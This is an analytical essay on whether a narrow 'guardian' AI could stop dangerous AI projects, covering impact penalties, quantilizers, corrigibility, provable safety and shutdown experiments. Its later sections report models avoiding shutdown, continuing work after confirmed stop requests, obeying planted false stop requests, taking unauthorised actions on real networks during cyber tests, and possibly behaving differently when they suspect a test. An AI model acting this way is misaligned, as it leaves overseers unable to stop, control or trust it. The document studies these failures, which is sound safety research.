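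This is a better reply than Turchin's because it explains why the power required varies. A limited AI might only have to read inspection records if every government with large data centres agreed to close dangerous projects, but it would have to overpower all of them if none agreed. However, people usually favour pivotal acts because they expect governments not to help. Another commenter on Critch's post made this point, writing that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. Political support could therefore make a limited AI design workable, but where that support would come from remains an open question.

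### Capped systems and tools without goals

Goertzel accepted that his AI nanny would have general ability, but argued that this would not bring back the whole alignment problem because the nanny would not radically rewrite itself. Turchin cites a similar argument from Alex Mennen that if an AI does not rapidly improve itself, people can monitor its goals more easily, and its understanding of those goals will differ less from theirs.

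Limiting an AI's ability to redesign itself does make the problem smaller, because an AI that keeps changing may be a different system by the time its makers finish studying it. But if its goals were wrong from the start, a system somewhat smarter than every human could do enormous harm without changing its own code. The limit is also harder to define than it was in 2011, because AI models already do part of the work of building new ones. A guardian that never changed its own code could still help people design a more capable successor.

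Ngo suggested instead that people might build an AI that understands the world much better than they do but is much less inclined to pursue goals. He argued that training a network mainly to predict things might not give it the mental machinery that people use to get what they want. An AI trained on mathematics would not face the constant pressure to survive that shaped human evolution. Ngo did not expect AI to stay less goal-driven than people at every level of intelligence, but he hoped it would do so for long enough to help solve alignment.

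Yudkowsky told Ngo that an AGI at the level of a "village idiot", trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, but he worried more about one at the level of Einstein. He thought help with alignment was among the most dangerous things to ask an AI for, because the AI would have to write AI code and understand human psychology in detail. He thought engineering tiny machines was less dangerous, though still deadly if it went wrong. He expected any working solution to consist almost entirely of keeping the AI from thinking about subjects it did not need.

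The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander reviewed this exchange in *Practically a Book Review* on Astral Codex Ten, where he set out the best case for a tool AI that takes a pivotal action. A chess engine can beat every human but cannot drive a car or consider whether driving would be useful. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a program able to beat the best players would be clever enough to give up chess for philosophy. He was wrong, and tools have kept getting stronger for decades without becoming agents. Someone might therefore build a tool that only designs tiny machines, use it to design one that melts GPUs, and then take the time needed to solve alignment.

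Alexander had once found this argument convincing, but Yudkowsky's objections changed his mind. One objection is that a plan can be dangerous even if the AI never carries it out. Users need the AI for plans they could not have thought of themselves, so they will probably receive a design they do not fully understand. They would have to check that the machines in the design do what they asked for and nothing more. His other objection is that a system that makes excellent plans is only a small change away from one that acts on them. Nate Soares, who moderated the discussion, noted that some listeners would still see a difference between describing a plan and carrying it out. Yudkowsky agreed that there is one, but said it amounts to "one line of outer shell command", meaning a short piece of code that runs whatever the planner suggests.

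Alexander illustrates this with an imaginary language model that predicts text perfectly. If asked, it could write a correct paper solving alignment, and it could also correctly describe what a hostile superintelligence would do next. It would then have everything needed to be that superintelligence except a connection between the description and the world. Alexander admits that the assumptions are silly, and he thinks this case is less dangerous than many others because the model is not trying to make that connection itself.

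By 2026, developers were routinely and deliberately giving language models the means to run code, use websites and complete long tasks, because customers find a system that acts more useful than one that only advises. A plan that relies on keeping planners separate from agents therefore also relies on everyone who has a planner not to turn it into an agent, even if planners don't inevitably become agents.

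### What the proof of the Riemann hypothesis changed

Before 2026, nobody could check much of this argument against events. But Arbital's examples of achievements too small to change the race include two unusually specific ones, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the oracle confined to machine-checked proofs. The proof now exists, and so does something close to the oracle.

Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns where a certain function equals zero, and it limits how far the number of primes below any given number can stray from a standard estimate. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

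The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same file. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is the Riemann hypothesis as experts had already stated it in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof. The checkers read an inert copy, so malicious code hidden in the original could not affect the result.

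These precautions closely resemble those Arbital imagined for its oracle. People did not have to trust Claude or understand its reasoning to know that the answer was right. So far they have learned little more than that the answer is right. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop". The main difference from the oracle is that nobody threw the proof away, so mathematicians can search it for new ideas.

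The Riemann proof has not changed the race in the way that a pivotal act would, because knowing the theorem gives no developer a way to stop another. By then, mathematics had become another area in which the laboratories competed. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes the six months before the proof. In May, OpenAI announced that one of its models had settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known geometry problem. In September, the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a month later it released 706 significant results at once. On the day of the Riemann proof, Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster also announced a stronger result on Navier–Stokes than OpenAI's.

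Arbital's classification was therefore right, but this was an easy test of the larger argument, because few people had ever thought that a theorem about prime numbers could stop an AI project. Yudkowsky told Ngo in 2021 that if someone found a pivotal act that needed only proofs of theorems, it would immediately become the obvious line of research. AI can now supply the proofs, but there is still no known theorem whose proof would help stop an AI project.

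It is harder to say what the proof implies about the system that found it. Williams quotes Yudkowsky calling the hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and comparing the announcement to a private company revealing that it had made a million tons of enriched uranium. Five years earlier, in Ngo and Yudkowsky's *Ngo’s view on alignment difficulty*, he wrote that he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the hypothesis before the world ended. He said that designing tiny machines that proteins could build was a different order of problem. The two remarks are compatible, because a warning sign can come before a disaster without causing it. But if the two problems are so different, proving theorems is limited evidence that an AI is close to designing such machines.

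In the same period he had told Ngo that a fairly shallow system might prove one theorem slightly beyond human reach. It could do so by storing a vast number of small patterns and searching them very deeply, without understanding mathematics as people do. Nobody yet knows how far this describes what happened in November. Alpöge also did part of the thinking. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he started in a simpler area and then steered the work towards another, where he hoped to combine two ideas. He says Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end.

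*Thane Ruthenis's Shortform* described two possibilities before the Riemann proof appeared. If language models can do original work only as far as human experts teach them to, their mathematics will stay useful but fairly dull. If their originality in mathematics can grow without limit, it may grow in every other field as well. The proof makes the second possibility more likely, though its 17 million unexplained lines are also roughly what the first would produce at enormous scale. Williams adds that models that solve the hardest problems in mathematics may still struggle to plan a wedding, but that similar mathematical skill could help improve AI itself. In that case, the proofs would be a sign that the race is speeding up.

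### Can developers remove one ability and keep the rest?

A limited AI could be both narrow enough to trust and strong enough to stop others if its designers could keep the abilities it needs and remove those that make it dangerous. Yudkowsky says they cannot, and compares the problem to building a system that drives red cars very well but cannot drive blue ones. A designer might get it to refuse to drive blue cars, but training it on red ones will teach it to drive both.

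Yudkowsky told Ngo that he had once argued with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected that developers would have to train AI on many separate subjects, with little carrying over between them. Yudkowsky pointed out that people can design cars even though the human brain has no region for it, as it does for vision. The language model GPT-3 later turned out to generalise more widely, and with a simpler structure, than even he had argued. Arbital makes a related point about proposals to limit an AGI's ambitions by removing its "drive" or "emotion". Designers cannot tell which abilities can be separated from the rest unless they know what the system's parts are and how they fit together.

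The commenter who compared AI to phone apps had suggested removing computer code from a language model's training data. In October 2026 the Chinese laboratory Moonshot reported trying a narrower version of this idea. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026), the company removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, which was still far above the previous model's 33%.

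The removal doubled the share of the test that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but this effect was small compared with the progress from one model to the next. The score rose by 48 percentage points instead of the 57.5 it would have risen without the removal, so the removal cancelled about a sixth of the gain. This is probably because breaking into a computer takes mostly the same skills as writing and repairing software, which Moonshot wanted to keep. The result fits Yudkowsky's comparison well, although one score from one company is not enough to tell how much more a stricter filter would have removed.

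Knowledge seems easier to remove than skill. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch after filtering out documents that could help someone make a biological weapon. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents and a trained classifier to select which of those to remove. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models further on the forbidden subject. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), more than ten times as much as models could withstand when developers added safeguards only after the main training. The researchers saw no loss of ability in other subjects.

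But the filtered models could still reason about the dangerous information they lacked, and use it when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. They were also small for language models, at 6.9 billion parameters, and a much more capable model might work out some of the missing facts itself.

Building a narrow guardian would also mean removing far more than either experiment attempted. Moonshot and *Deep Ignorance* each tried to remove one dangerous subject from a general model. A guardian's designer would want to keep one powerful and dangerous ability, such as breaking into rivals' computers, and remove nearly everything else the system could use to escape control or pursue some other goal. But hacking depends on programming, on planning several steps ahead and often on predicting what people will do, so removing those abilities would also remove the ability to hack.

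The other way to get a narrow system is to build it narrow from the start. DeepMind did this with AlphaFold 2, which in 2020 predicted the shapes of most proteins it was tested on with high accuracy but cannot hold a conversation or make everyday plans. Yudkowsky recalls critics who had doubted that even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold without planet-sized computers. He also imagines an AI using protein design to build its first tiny machines, so a narrow system has already gone far beyond human skill in a field close to the one that worries him most.

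### Where the argument is strongest

The argument depends most on the premise that great power requires general ability. If that is false, people could build a system strong enough to stop every dangerous project but too narrow to pursue any other goal, and the difficulty of aligning a general AI would not matter. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports the premise in practice but does not show that it always holds.

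In the fields where AI has recently advanced most strikingly, the strongest systems are general models. Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis and also writes emails, and the OpenAI models that broke into the UK AI Security Institute's test network are general too. A developer who wants the most powerful AI available for hacking or mathematics therefore gets many other abilities too. This is partly because companies have spent more on general models, since one general model earns more than a hundred narrow ones. Narrow systems may still be able to reach the same level, and AlphaFold 2 and chess engines are evidence that in some fields they can.

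Those narrow successes, though, involved problems governed by fixed rules. The rules of chess do not change during a game, and a protein does not fold differently because someone is predicting its shape. An AI project that expects an attack will hide its computers, keep copies of its work and change its plans. Stopping it means responding to whatever it does next, and people need general intelligence for that kind of problem. Even the cyber result falls well short of this, because nobody was defending the test network. A laboratory that lost its data to an intruder could restore it from a backup and carry on.

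Enough people can supply the general intelligence that a narrow system lacks. A government that uses narrow software to search records, and its own officials to interpret the findings, has both a trustworthy system and the power to act. The argument that a system narrow enough to trust is too weak to stop others is therefore strong against a small group hoping to stop the whole world with one machine, but much weaker against a group of willing states. The states' power to stop a project, however, comes from courts, police and control over the supply of chips, and AI is one of the tools they use.

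The claim that general ability brings back the alignment problem also needs qualifying, because general ability is not deadly at every level. General models are already in wide use and have not tried to take over the world. Ngo's hope that useful systems would arrive well before deadly ones has held up so far. But Yudkowsky's claim is about systems that could overpower every rival at once, and no existing model has shown that it can do this. Nobody knows how much further AI has to advance before one can, or whether AI would first reach a stage where it was strong enough to stop others and still safe to use. Christiano and others doubt that stopping others requires one decisive system.

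## Can an AI be built to finish one task and then stop?

Even if developers could build an AI strong enough to stop every rival and safe enough to switch on, it would still have to stop after finishing its task. A dishwasher runs through a fixed series of steps and stops after the last one, whether or not the plates are clean. An AI that chooses its own steps to bring about a result has no fixed last step, so it continues for as long as anything it could do would make the result slightly more certain.

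### Why checking always pays

Suppose a government orders an AI to make sure that one unlicensed training run has ended. The AI scores 1 if the run has ended and 0 if it has not, and it always takes the action with the highest expected score. It sends the data centre a legal order, sees the power consumption fall, and estimates a 0.99 chance that the run has ended. A check would let it find and stop any machines still running, which would raise the chance to 0.999. A second check would raise it to 0.9999. Since the score includes no penalty for checking, another check always has a higher expected score than stopping.

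MIRI's *AI Alignment* (2016), the transcript of a talk by Yudkowsky, makes this point with the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which is ordered to fill a cauldron and floods the workshop. Even a score limited to 1 or 0 doesn't limit the effort spent on a task, because the probability of success can always get a little closer to 1. In another MIRI talk, *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, Soares adds that parts of a system can be open-ended even if its overall goal is not, such as a routine that keeps memory use as low as possible.

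The obvious remedy is to penalize effort. If each check carries a penalty of 0.001, the first is still worth making, because it gains 0.009. The second would gain only 0.0009, less than the penalty, so the AI skips it and stops.

The design then depends on penalizing the AI correctly for the resources it uses and the harm it causes. Omitting a penalty does more damage here than setting one at the wrong level. Each check gains a tenth as much as the one before, so if the penalty for checking were a thousand times too low, the AI would make four checks instead of one. But it might also be able to make sure of success by cutting off the district's electricity for a day. If its designers had penalized the use of computing time and inspectors' hours but not harm to a nearby hospital, the power cut would carry almost no penalty. An AI that compares thousands of plans will tend to find the ones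 whose drawbacks its designers failed to penalize, because those plans have the lowest total penalties.

Ending one training run is also an unusually easy task. An AI told to end all dangerous AI development would have to allow for hidden projects anywhere in the world. If it were only 90% sure it had found them all, a search that raised this to 95% would gain 0.05, enough to justify fifty times the penalty for a check.

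### Settling for good enough

A different remedy is to let the AI take any plan *a* that is good enough, meaning that its expected score, E[u | a], is at least some threshold *t*. Researchers call this *satisficing*. If *t* is 0.95, the AI in the example can stop after the legal order, because that plan's expected score is 0.99.

But it could also cut off the district's electricity, because that plan passes the threshold too. A threshold only rules out plans that are too weak, so it doesn't prevent drastic ones. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, points out that an AI could meet its threshold by rewriting itself to look for the best plan. He wants an AI that stops once things are going pretty well and would not approve of building a helper that tries harder, but he lists this as an open problem.

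Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that satisficing would probably reduce performance too much to be worthwhile, because it weakens all of an AI's planning, including where strong planning would do no harm. This loss would be especially serious for an AI meant to stop others, since its rivals would be planning at full strength.

### Penalties for side effects

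Designers could instead charge the AI for changing the world, which would save them from having to list everything it must leave alone. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, write the AI's overall score as

U = u − μR

where *u* is the score for the task, *R* measures the AI's impact on the world, and *μ* sets how heavily that impact counts. The task score needs an upper limit, or the AI might accept an enormous impact in return for an enormous score.

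In the training-run example, suppose the legal order has a 0.99 chance of success and an impact of 0.02, while the power cut has a 0.999 chance of success and an impact of 0.6. If *μ* is 1, the order scores 0.97 and the power cut 0.399, so the AI sends the order. It would do the same for any *μ* from 0.02 to 49. With a weight of 0.01 or less it would cut the power, and with a weight of 50 or more it would do nothing, since doing nothing scores 0. The designers therefore have plenty of room for error in the weight, provided they can measure impact.

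Measuring impact is much harder, because every action changes something. Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world in which the AI runs with one in which a chance fault kept it from starting. They would describe each world by millions or even billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. In one version, *R* is the largest difference the AI makes to the probability of any combination of these facts. They hope an AI could not gain great power without changing some of these facts.

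Arbital's *Low impact* lists ways such measures could fail. An AI that cured cancer might kill other people to keep the death rate where it would have been without the cure. Because weather is chaotic, any action changes next year's storms, so an AI might treat steering a storm as no worse than leaving it alone. Two AIs with the same orders might each count their own impact as almost zero, because the other would have done the job anyway.

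The more basic difficulty for limited AI is that a pivotal act is supposed to have a huge impact. If an AI closes dozens of large AI projects, for example, share prices on the Shanghai stock exchange will change. A penalty on impact heavy enough to make the AI safe would also keep it from doing its job, or push it towards a version of the job that was likely to fail.

Designers could exempt the task's own consequences from the penalty, but Arbital argues that this allows too much. If an AI paints cars pink with tiny self-replicating machines, the machines' later spread is also a consequence of the task. To separate the consequences people want from those they don't, designers would have to explain human values to the AI, which the penalty was meant to make unnecessary.

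An impact measure might still be useful for warning operators. Arbital suggests that the AI could show its operators the largest expected effects of each plan and wait for approval. The measure would need to identify every large effect, but it would not need to distinguish good effects from bad ones. However, the AI could act only as fast as its operators could review the effects.

### Quantilizers

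Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed keeping an AI close to what people ordinarily do. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the design, called a *quantilizer*. A quantilizer starts from a range of ordinary plans, such as those a person might try, each weighted by how likely the person is to try it. It ranks the plans by expected score, keeps the best fraction *q*, and picks one of those at random. If *q* is 1, it imitates the person. As *q* shrinks towards zero, its choice approaches the best plan the person might conceivably try.

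This design comes with a guarantee, which Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states formally. If a person would choose a plan with probability D, the quantilizer chooses it with probability at most D/q. No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so the expected harm cannot grow by more than that factor either:

expected harm ≤ ordinary harm ÷ q

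If an ordinary plan has a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe and *q* is 1%, the quantilizer's chance is at most one in 10,000. This limit holds even if the designers have not thought of the possible catastrophes, a guarantee that no other remedy described so far offers.

A quantilizer is safe because it does roughly what people do, so the guarantee disappears when the task is something people's ordinary plans would almost never achieve, such as stopping every rival AI project. Suppose only one ordinary plan in a billion would do this. With *q* at 1%, the quantilizer would pick such a plan at most once in ten million attempts. To pick one reliably, it would need a *q* of about one in a billion. The bound on its chance of catastrophe would then be a millionth divided by a billionth, or 1,000, which guarantees nothing because no probability can exceed 1.

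The risk also accumulates with repeated use. A guardian that made one such decision a day for twenty years would make about 7,300 of them. If each carried the full one in 10,000 risk that the bound permits, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 52%.

Developers also need a source of ordinary plans. They might train one AI to imitate a trusted person and then keep a second AI close to the imitation. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) shows that the second AI can still stray from what the person would do. The imitator has not seen enough to rule out some actions that the person would never take, so it must treat them as possible, and the second AI may then choose them.

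Carey tested quantilizers on three simple games in which the stated score differed from what the designer wanted. In one, a pinball game, a player can keep scoring by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers did better at what the designer wanted than AIs that maximised the stated score. But they clearly beat plain imitation in only one game and did somewhat worse in the other two.

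### Corrigibility and the off switch

If an AI does not stop by itself, people may want to switch it off. *Corrigibility* is an AI's readiness to let them do so. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists the four requirements for corrigibility that Soares and colleagues set out in 2015. A corrigible AI tolerates or helps with attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and keeps itself correctable as it changes. The narrower *shutdown problem* is to design an AI that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise does its work competently.

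In the simplest design, the AI scores 1 for finishing its task if nobody has pressed the button, and 1 for shutting down safely if somebody has. Suppose it expects 0.99 from the task and 0.999 from shutting down, which is easier. It then gains by getting someone to press the button. If shutting down were worth only 0.5, it would gain by keeping people away from the button. Designers can try to cancel both incentives by adding a correction, θ, to the score for shutting down:

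θ = best expected task score − best expected shutdown score

Here θ is −0.009, and both outcomes are worth 0.99. The AI no longer has a reason to press the button or guard it, but it also has no reason to keep the button working. According to MIRI, such an AI behaves as if nobody will ever press the button. It might accept an update that deletes the button's code as useless, or build helpers that ignore the button.

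Later theorems suggest that the problem extends beyond this formula. Thorstad describes one by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which rests on six assumptions about an AI's preferences and how it plans. An AI that satisfies them will try to prevent its shutdown if it expects to do better by continuing to run, and to cause its shutdown if it expects to do worse. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single score for an AI to maximise can satisfy all the requirements of corrigibility across a broad class of situations.

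Some researchers therefore use several scores in strict order of priority, with safety above the task. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on interrupting AI agents, notes that one such design works only if the AI's surroundings can tolerate the AI stopping. Yudkowsky raises the same concern about an AI stopped halfway through building tiny machines, and says its abort button has to switch off the machines as well.

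Thorstad doubts that the theorems show much about disasters, because Thornley's theorem concerns an AI that nobody has yet asked to stop. A request to stop is evidence that something has gone wrong, and an AI that cares at all about what people want has a further reason to obey. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat what it has found on a walk, but drops it when told to. Even an AI that sometimes disobeyed could be far from causing a disaster.

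This is a good reply to the claim that any capable AI would resist shutdown. But it assumes that the AI cares about human wishes, so its designers must already have had some success with alignment. A request to stop would also be weaker evidence for a guardian than for an ordinary assistant, because every project the guardian was about to close would have a reason to forge such a request or to threaten the people who could send a real one. Rivals could easily defeat a guardian that obeyed every request, but a guardian that chose which ones to obey might refuse a real one.

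Two newer proposals aim to remove an AI's reason to keep running. In one, Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents to have no preference about how long they run. In small grid games, the agents learned to choose at random between a shorter and a longer game, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whichever they chose. Thorstad objects that choosing at random gives up whatever only a longer run can achieve. Designers of a limited AI want it to be indifferent to running longer, but a guardian that chose at random when to finish might leave half its rivals untouched.

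*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) explores giving an AI the main goal of being shut down. The designers put an off switch where an AI could reach it only if it had dangerous abilities. A weaker AI cannot reach the switch, so it works on its secondary goal, the task. Conitzer discusses many ways this could go wrong. If pressing the switch did not end the AI, it might gather resources to make sure that the press had worked, which is the checking problem again. People might also keep restarting the AI with the switch further out of reach. The design suits a guardian badly, because an AI able to overpower every rival is the kind that the design is meant to make shut itself down before it starts work.

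### Proving limits mathematically

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed running powerful AI only with a mathematical proof that it obeys stated rules. A powerful AI could find the proof, and a simple program could check it. They also want hardware that refuses to run any code without such a proof.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, describes an approach with three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier proves that the AI's actions will meet the specification if the model is right, or puts a limit on the chance that they won't. Dalrymple designed the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) around this idea. Its plan was to build a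 "gatekeeper" that would check an AI's decisions in fields such as running an electricity grid. Because a gatekeeper checks what the AI proposes to do, nobody has to prove anything about the billions of numbers inside the AI.

Some limits are already easy to prove. A programmer can give a program a counter that ends it after a trillion steps, and a proof checker can confirm that it will halt. But the proof covers only that program, not other programs it started or people who acted on its advice.

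In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020) describe an AI and prove that, as it learns, it approaches a state in which it has no reason to seek power in the outside world. The AI runs in a sealed room, where it exchanges text with one operator. It tries to maximize only the reward it gets during the current session. Opening the door ends the session, so nothing the AI causes outside can increase that reward.

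The conditions are strict. The room must let no information out, and the possibilities the AI considers must include how the world actually works. The second condition requires so much computation that Cohen and colleagues call the design not "remotely tractable". The proof describes the AI's behaviour in the long run, so it gives less assurance about early sessions. It also covers only the AI's motives, not what the operator does afterwards. If the operator left the room with a plan for stopping every rival, people would have to judge the plan for themselves.

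A related but more practical idea is to limit how far ahead an AI plans. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Farquhar and colleagues rewarded language-model agents only for steps that an overseer approved of at the time. This stopped the agents from using early steps to set up cheating later. But a crude version would also prevent an AI from making the long-term plans that a guardian would presumably need.

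The main criticism of proof-based safety is that a proof is only as reliable as the model it is based on. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs concern symbols, and that nobody has models of the physical world detailed enough to give strong guarantees about it. Supporters answer that a model can be rough if it errs on the side of caution. This is plausible for an electricity grid, which engineers already model well. A model of the race between AI projects would have to predict the behavior of people who are trying to evade it. The specification would also be as hard to write as the impact measure, since it would have to define acceptable harm mathematically.

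AI has recently made proofs much easier to produce, which helps with the verifier but much less with the model and the specification. Existing proofs cover theorems, ordinary programs and idealised agents like the one in the sealed room, but no published proof covers a general AI acting freely among people. Convincing a rival that a limit holds would be a further problem.

### What current models do when people tell them to stop

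Christiano questioned whether anyone needs a formula for stopping. In a comment on *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, he suggested treating nearly all of Yudkowsky's problems as learning problems. People would reject plans with huge side effects, and the AI would learn to avoid such plans. Today's models are more like the AI Christiano described than the score-maximiser in the formulas, because developers train them on human examples and judgments. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether they have learned to stop.

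Thorstad reviews an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the researchers told the models to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. An instruction that put shutdown above everything else reduced Grok 4's rate to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply.

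Thorstad reasonably concludes that unclear instructions caused much of the resistance. That is reassuring about the models' aims, but someone who needs to stop an AI in an emergency may not have time to find the right wording.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, with 63,000 trials. The researchers took recordings of AI agents at work on computing tasks, inserted a request to stop, and observed what seven models did next. They used six kinds of request, from a plain order to a warning about the budget. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from their real operator.

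Across all seven models, the rate of failing to stop was 0.8% on one set of standard tasks, 3.6% on another, and 1.4% on replayed sessions from real software developers. The rate varied widely between models. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B failed to stop in 11.7% of trials on one set of tasks, while Anthropic's Fable 5 never exceeded 0.1% on any set. In most failures on the standard tasks, the model kept working without openly refusing to stop.

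Some models kept working even after they had confirmed that the request to stop was genuine, which accounted for 61% of the failures in the developers' sessions. They often explained that the work was unfinished. After one request to stop because the budget was nearly gone, Moonshot's Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". This resembles the AI that keeps checking, although a model's stated reason may not be what caused its behaviour.

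When Biyani and colleagues took away the signature, Fable 5's failure rate on one set of tasks rose from zero to 23%. They also hid false stop requests in files that the models had to read. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which usually obeyed real requests, stopped for 26 of the 32 false ones, while Fable 5 stopped for only one. A guardian would face the same trade-off between obeying real requests and resisting false ones, and its rivals would have reason to send it false ones. Signatures help, but they prove only that someone used the right key, and that person could be acting under threat.

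### Whether models stay within their task

An AI can also fail to stop by going beyond what its task allows. In a 2026 security test, the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 the narrow task of retrieving one protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

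Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four further cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The behaviour may be more common than that number suggests, because the company selected only the 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access for closer review. In all these tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models.

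Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to faults in the models, including a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Giving the models a narrow task therefore did not keep their actions narrow, as one would expect from the formulas. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

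### When a model suspects a test

Test results are harder to trust if models can tell they are being tested. Anthropic looks for signs in its models' internal workings that they suspect a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the company's finding that this suspicion appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2. The figures for three earlier models ranged from 32% to 36%.

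In the worst case, a model would break rules only when it did not suspect a test. Suppose such a model broke rules in 3% of test scenarios. If it suspected a test in half of them, it broke rules in 6% of the rest. If it suspected a test in 95% of them, it broke rules in 60% of the rest. The meaning of a low rate can therefore depend heavily on how suspicion affects the model. As cheema complains, Anthropic reports how often the model is suspicious but gives little idea of how much suspicion changes its behavior.

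One way to check whether models stop only because they recognise a test is to make tests harder to recognise. In the study by Biyani and colleagues, outside judges were significantly less likely to identify the replayed developers' sessions as tests than the standard tasks. If models stopped only when they recognised a test, they should have failed more often in those sessions. Their overall failure rate there was 1.4%, which was between the rates for the two standard sets, and four of the seven models never failed. This is mildly encouraging, although the sessions also differed in other ways, and the judges may not recognise the same tests that the models do.

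Suspecting a test can also make a model less careful. In the four cases Anthropic found in its own records, the models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to real systems. A guardian might also mistake its real task for a test, since an order to stop every dangerous AI project in the world would look more like a test than anything it had seen in ordinary work.

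## How long would the protection last?

An AI that does one job and then stops leaves people free to resume dangerous AI development. The people whose laboratories it closed still know how to build AI, and factories can replace the chips it destroyed. If the AI keeps running to prevent this, its job never ends, and it loses whatever safety came from stopping. This dilemma is more serious the faster the effects of a single intervention wear off.

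### The arithmetic of a single intervention

Suppose a limited AI disables most of the world's AI chips in one night and then shuts down. A share *s* of the world's computing capacity survives. From then on, capacity grows by a factor *k* each year. Developers also learn to do more with the same hardware, so each unit of compute does *g* times as much work as it did the year before. Compared with the night before the intervention, the useful total after *t* years is

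s × (kg)^t

The old level returns when this equals 1, which gives

t = ln(1/s) ÷ ln(kg)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Take some illustrative values: 1% of compute survives, compute doubles each year and efficiency triples. The useful total then grows sixfold a year, from 1% to 6% after one year and 36% after two, and it reaches the old level after about 2.6 years. If the growth rates stay the same, every later milestone also arrives 2.6 years late.

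Destroying more hardware adds little time. An intervention that left only 0.1% of compute would add about 1.3 years, but it would have to find nine-tenths of the chips that the other intervention missed. Ending efficiency research would add far more, because with *g* at 1 the old level takes about 6.6 years to return. But an AI that has already shut down cannot stop researchers from working, so the protection would last that long only if someone else kept the research from resuming.

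### How the inputs compare with current estimates

Current estimates mostly suggest a faster return. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. It also estimates that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. A value of 2 for *k* is low by recent standards, but it may still be reasonable for the years after an intervention, since investors might hesitate to pay for data centres that another intervention could destroy.

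Efficiency is harder to measure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of annual growth, ranging from just under threefold to about fourfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates 16- to 60-fold annual growth, measured by the compute needed to match an earlier model's capabilities. This measure may fit rebuilding after an intervention better, since people would also be trying to regain an earlier level.

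| Share that survives | Yearly growth in compute | Yearly growth in efficiency | Years until the old level returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2× | 3× | 2.6 |
| 0.1% | 2× | 3× | 3.9 |
| 1% | 2× | none | 6.6 |
| 1% | none | 3× | 4.2 |
| 1% | 3.3× | 3× | 2.0 |
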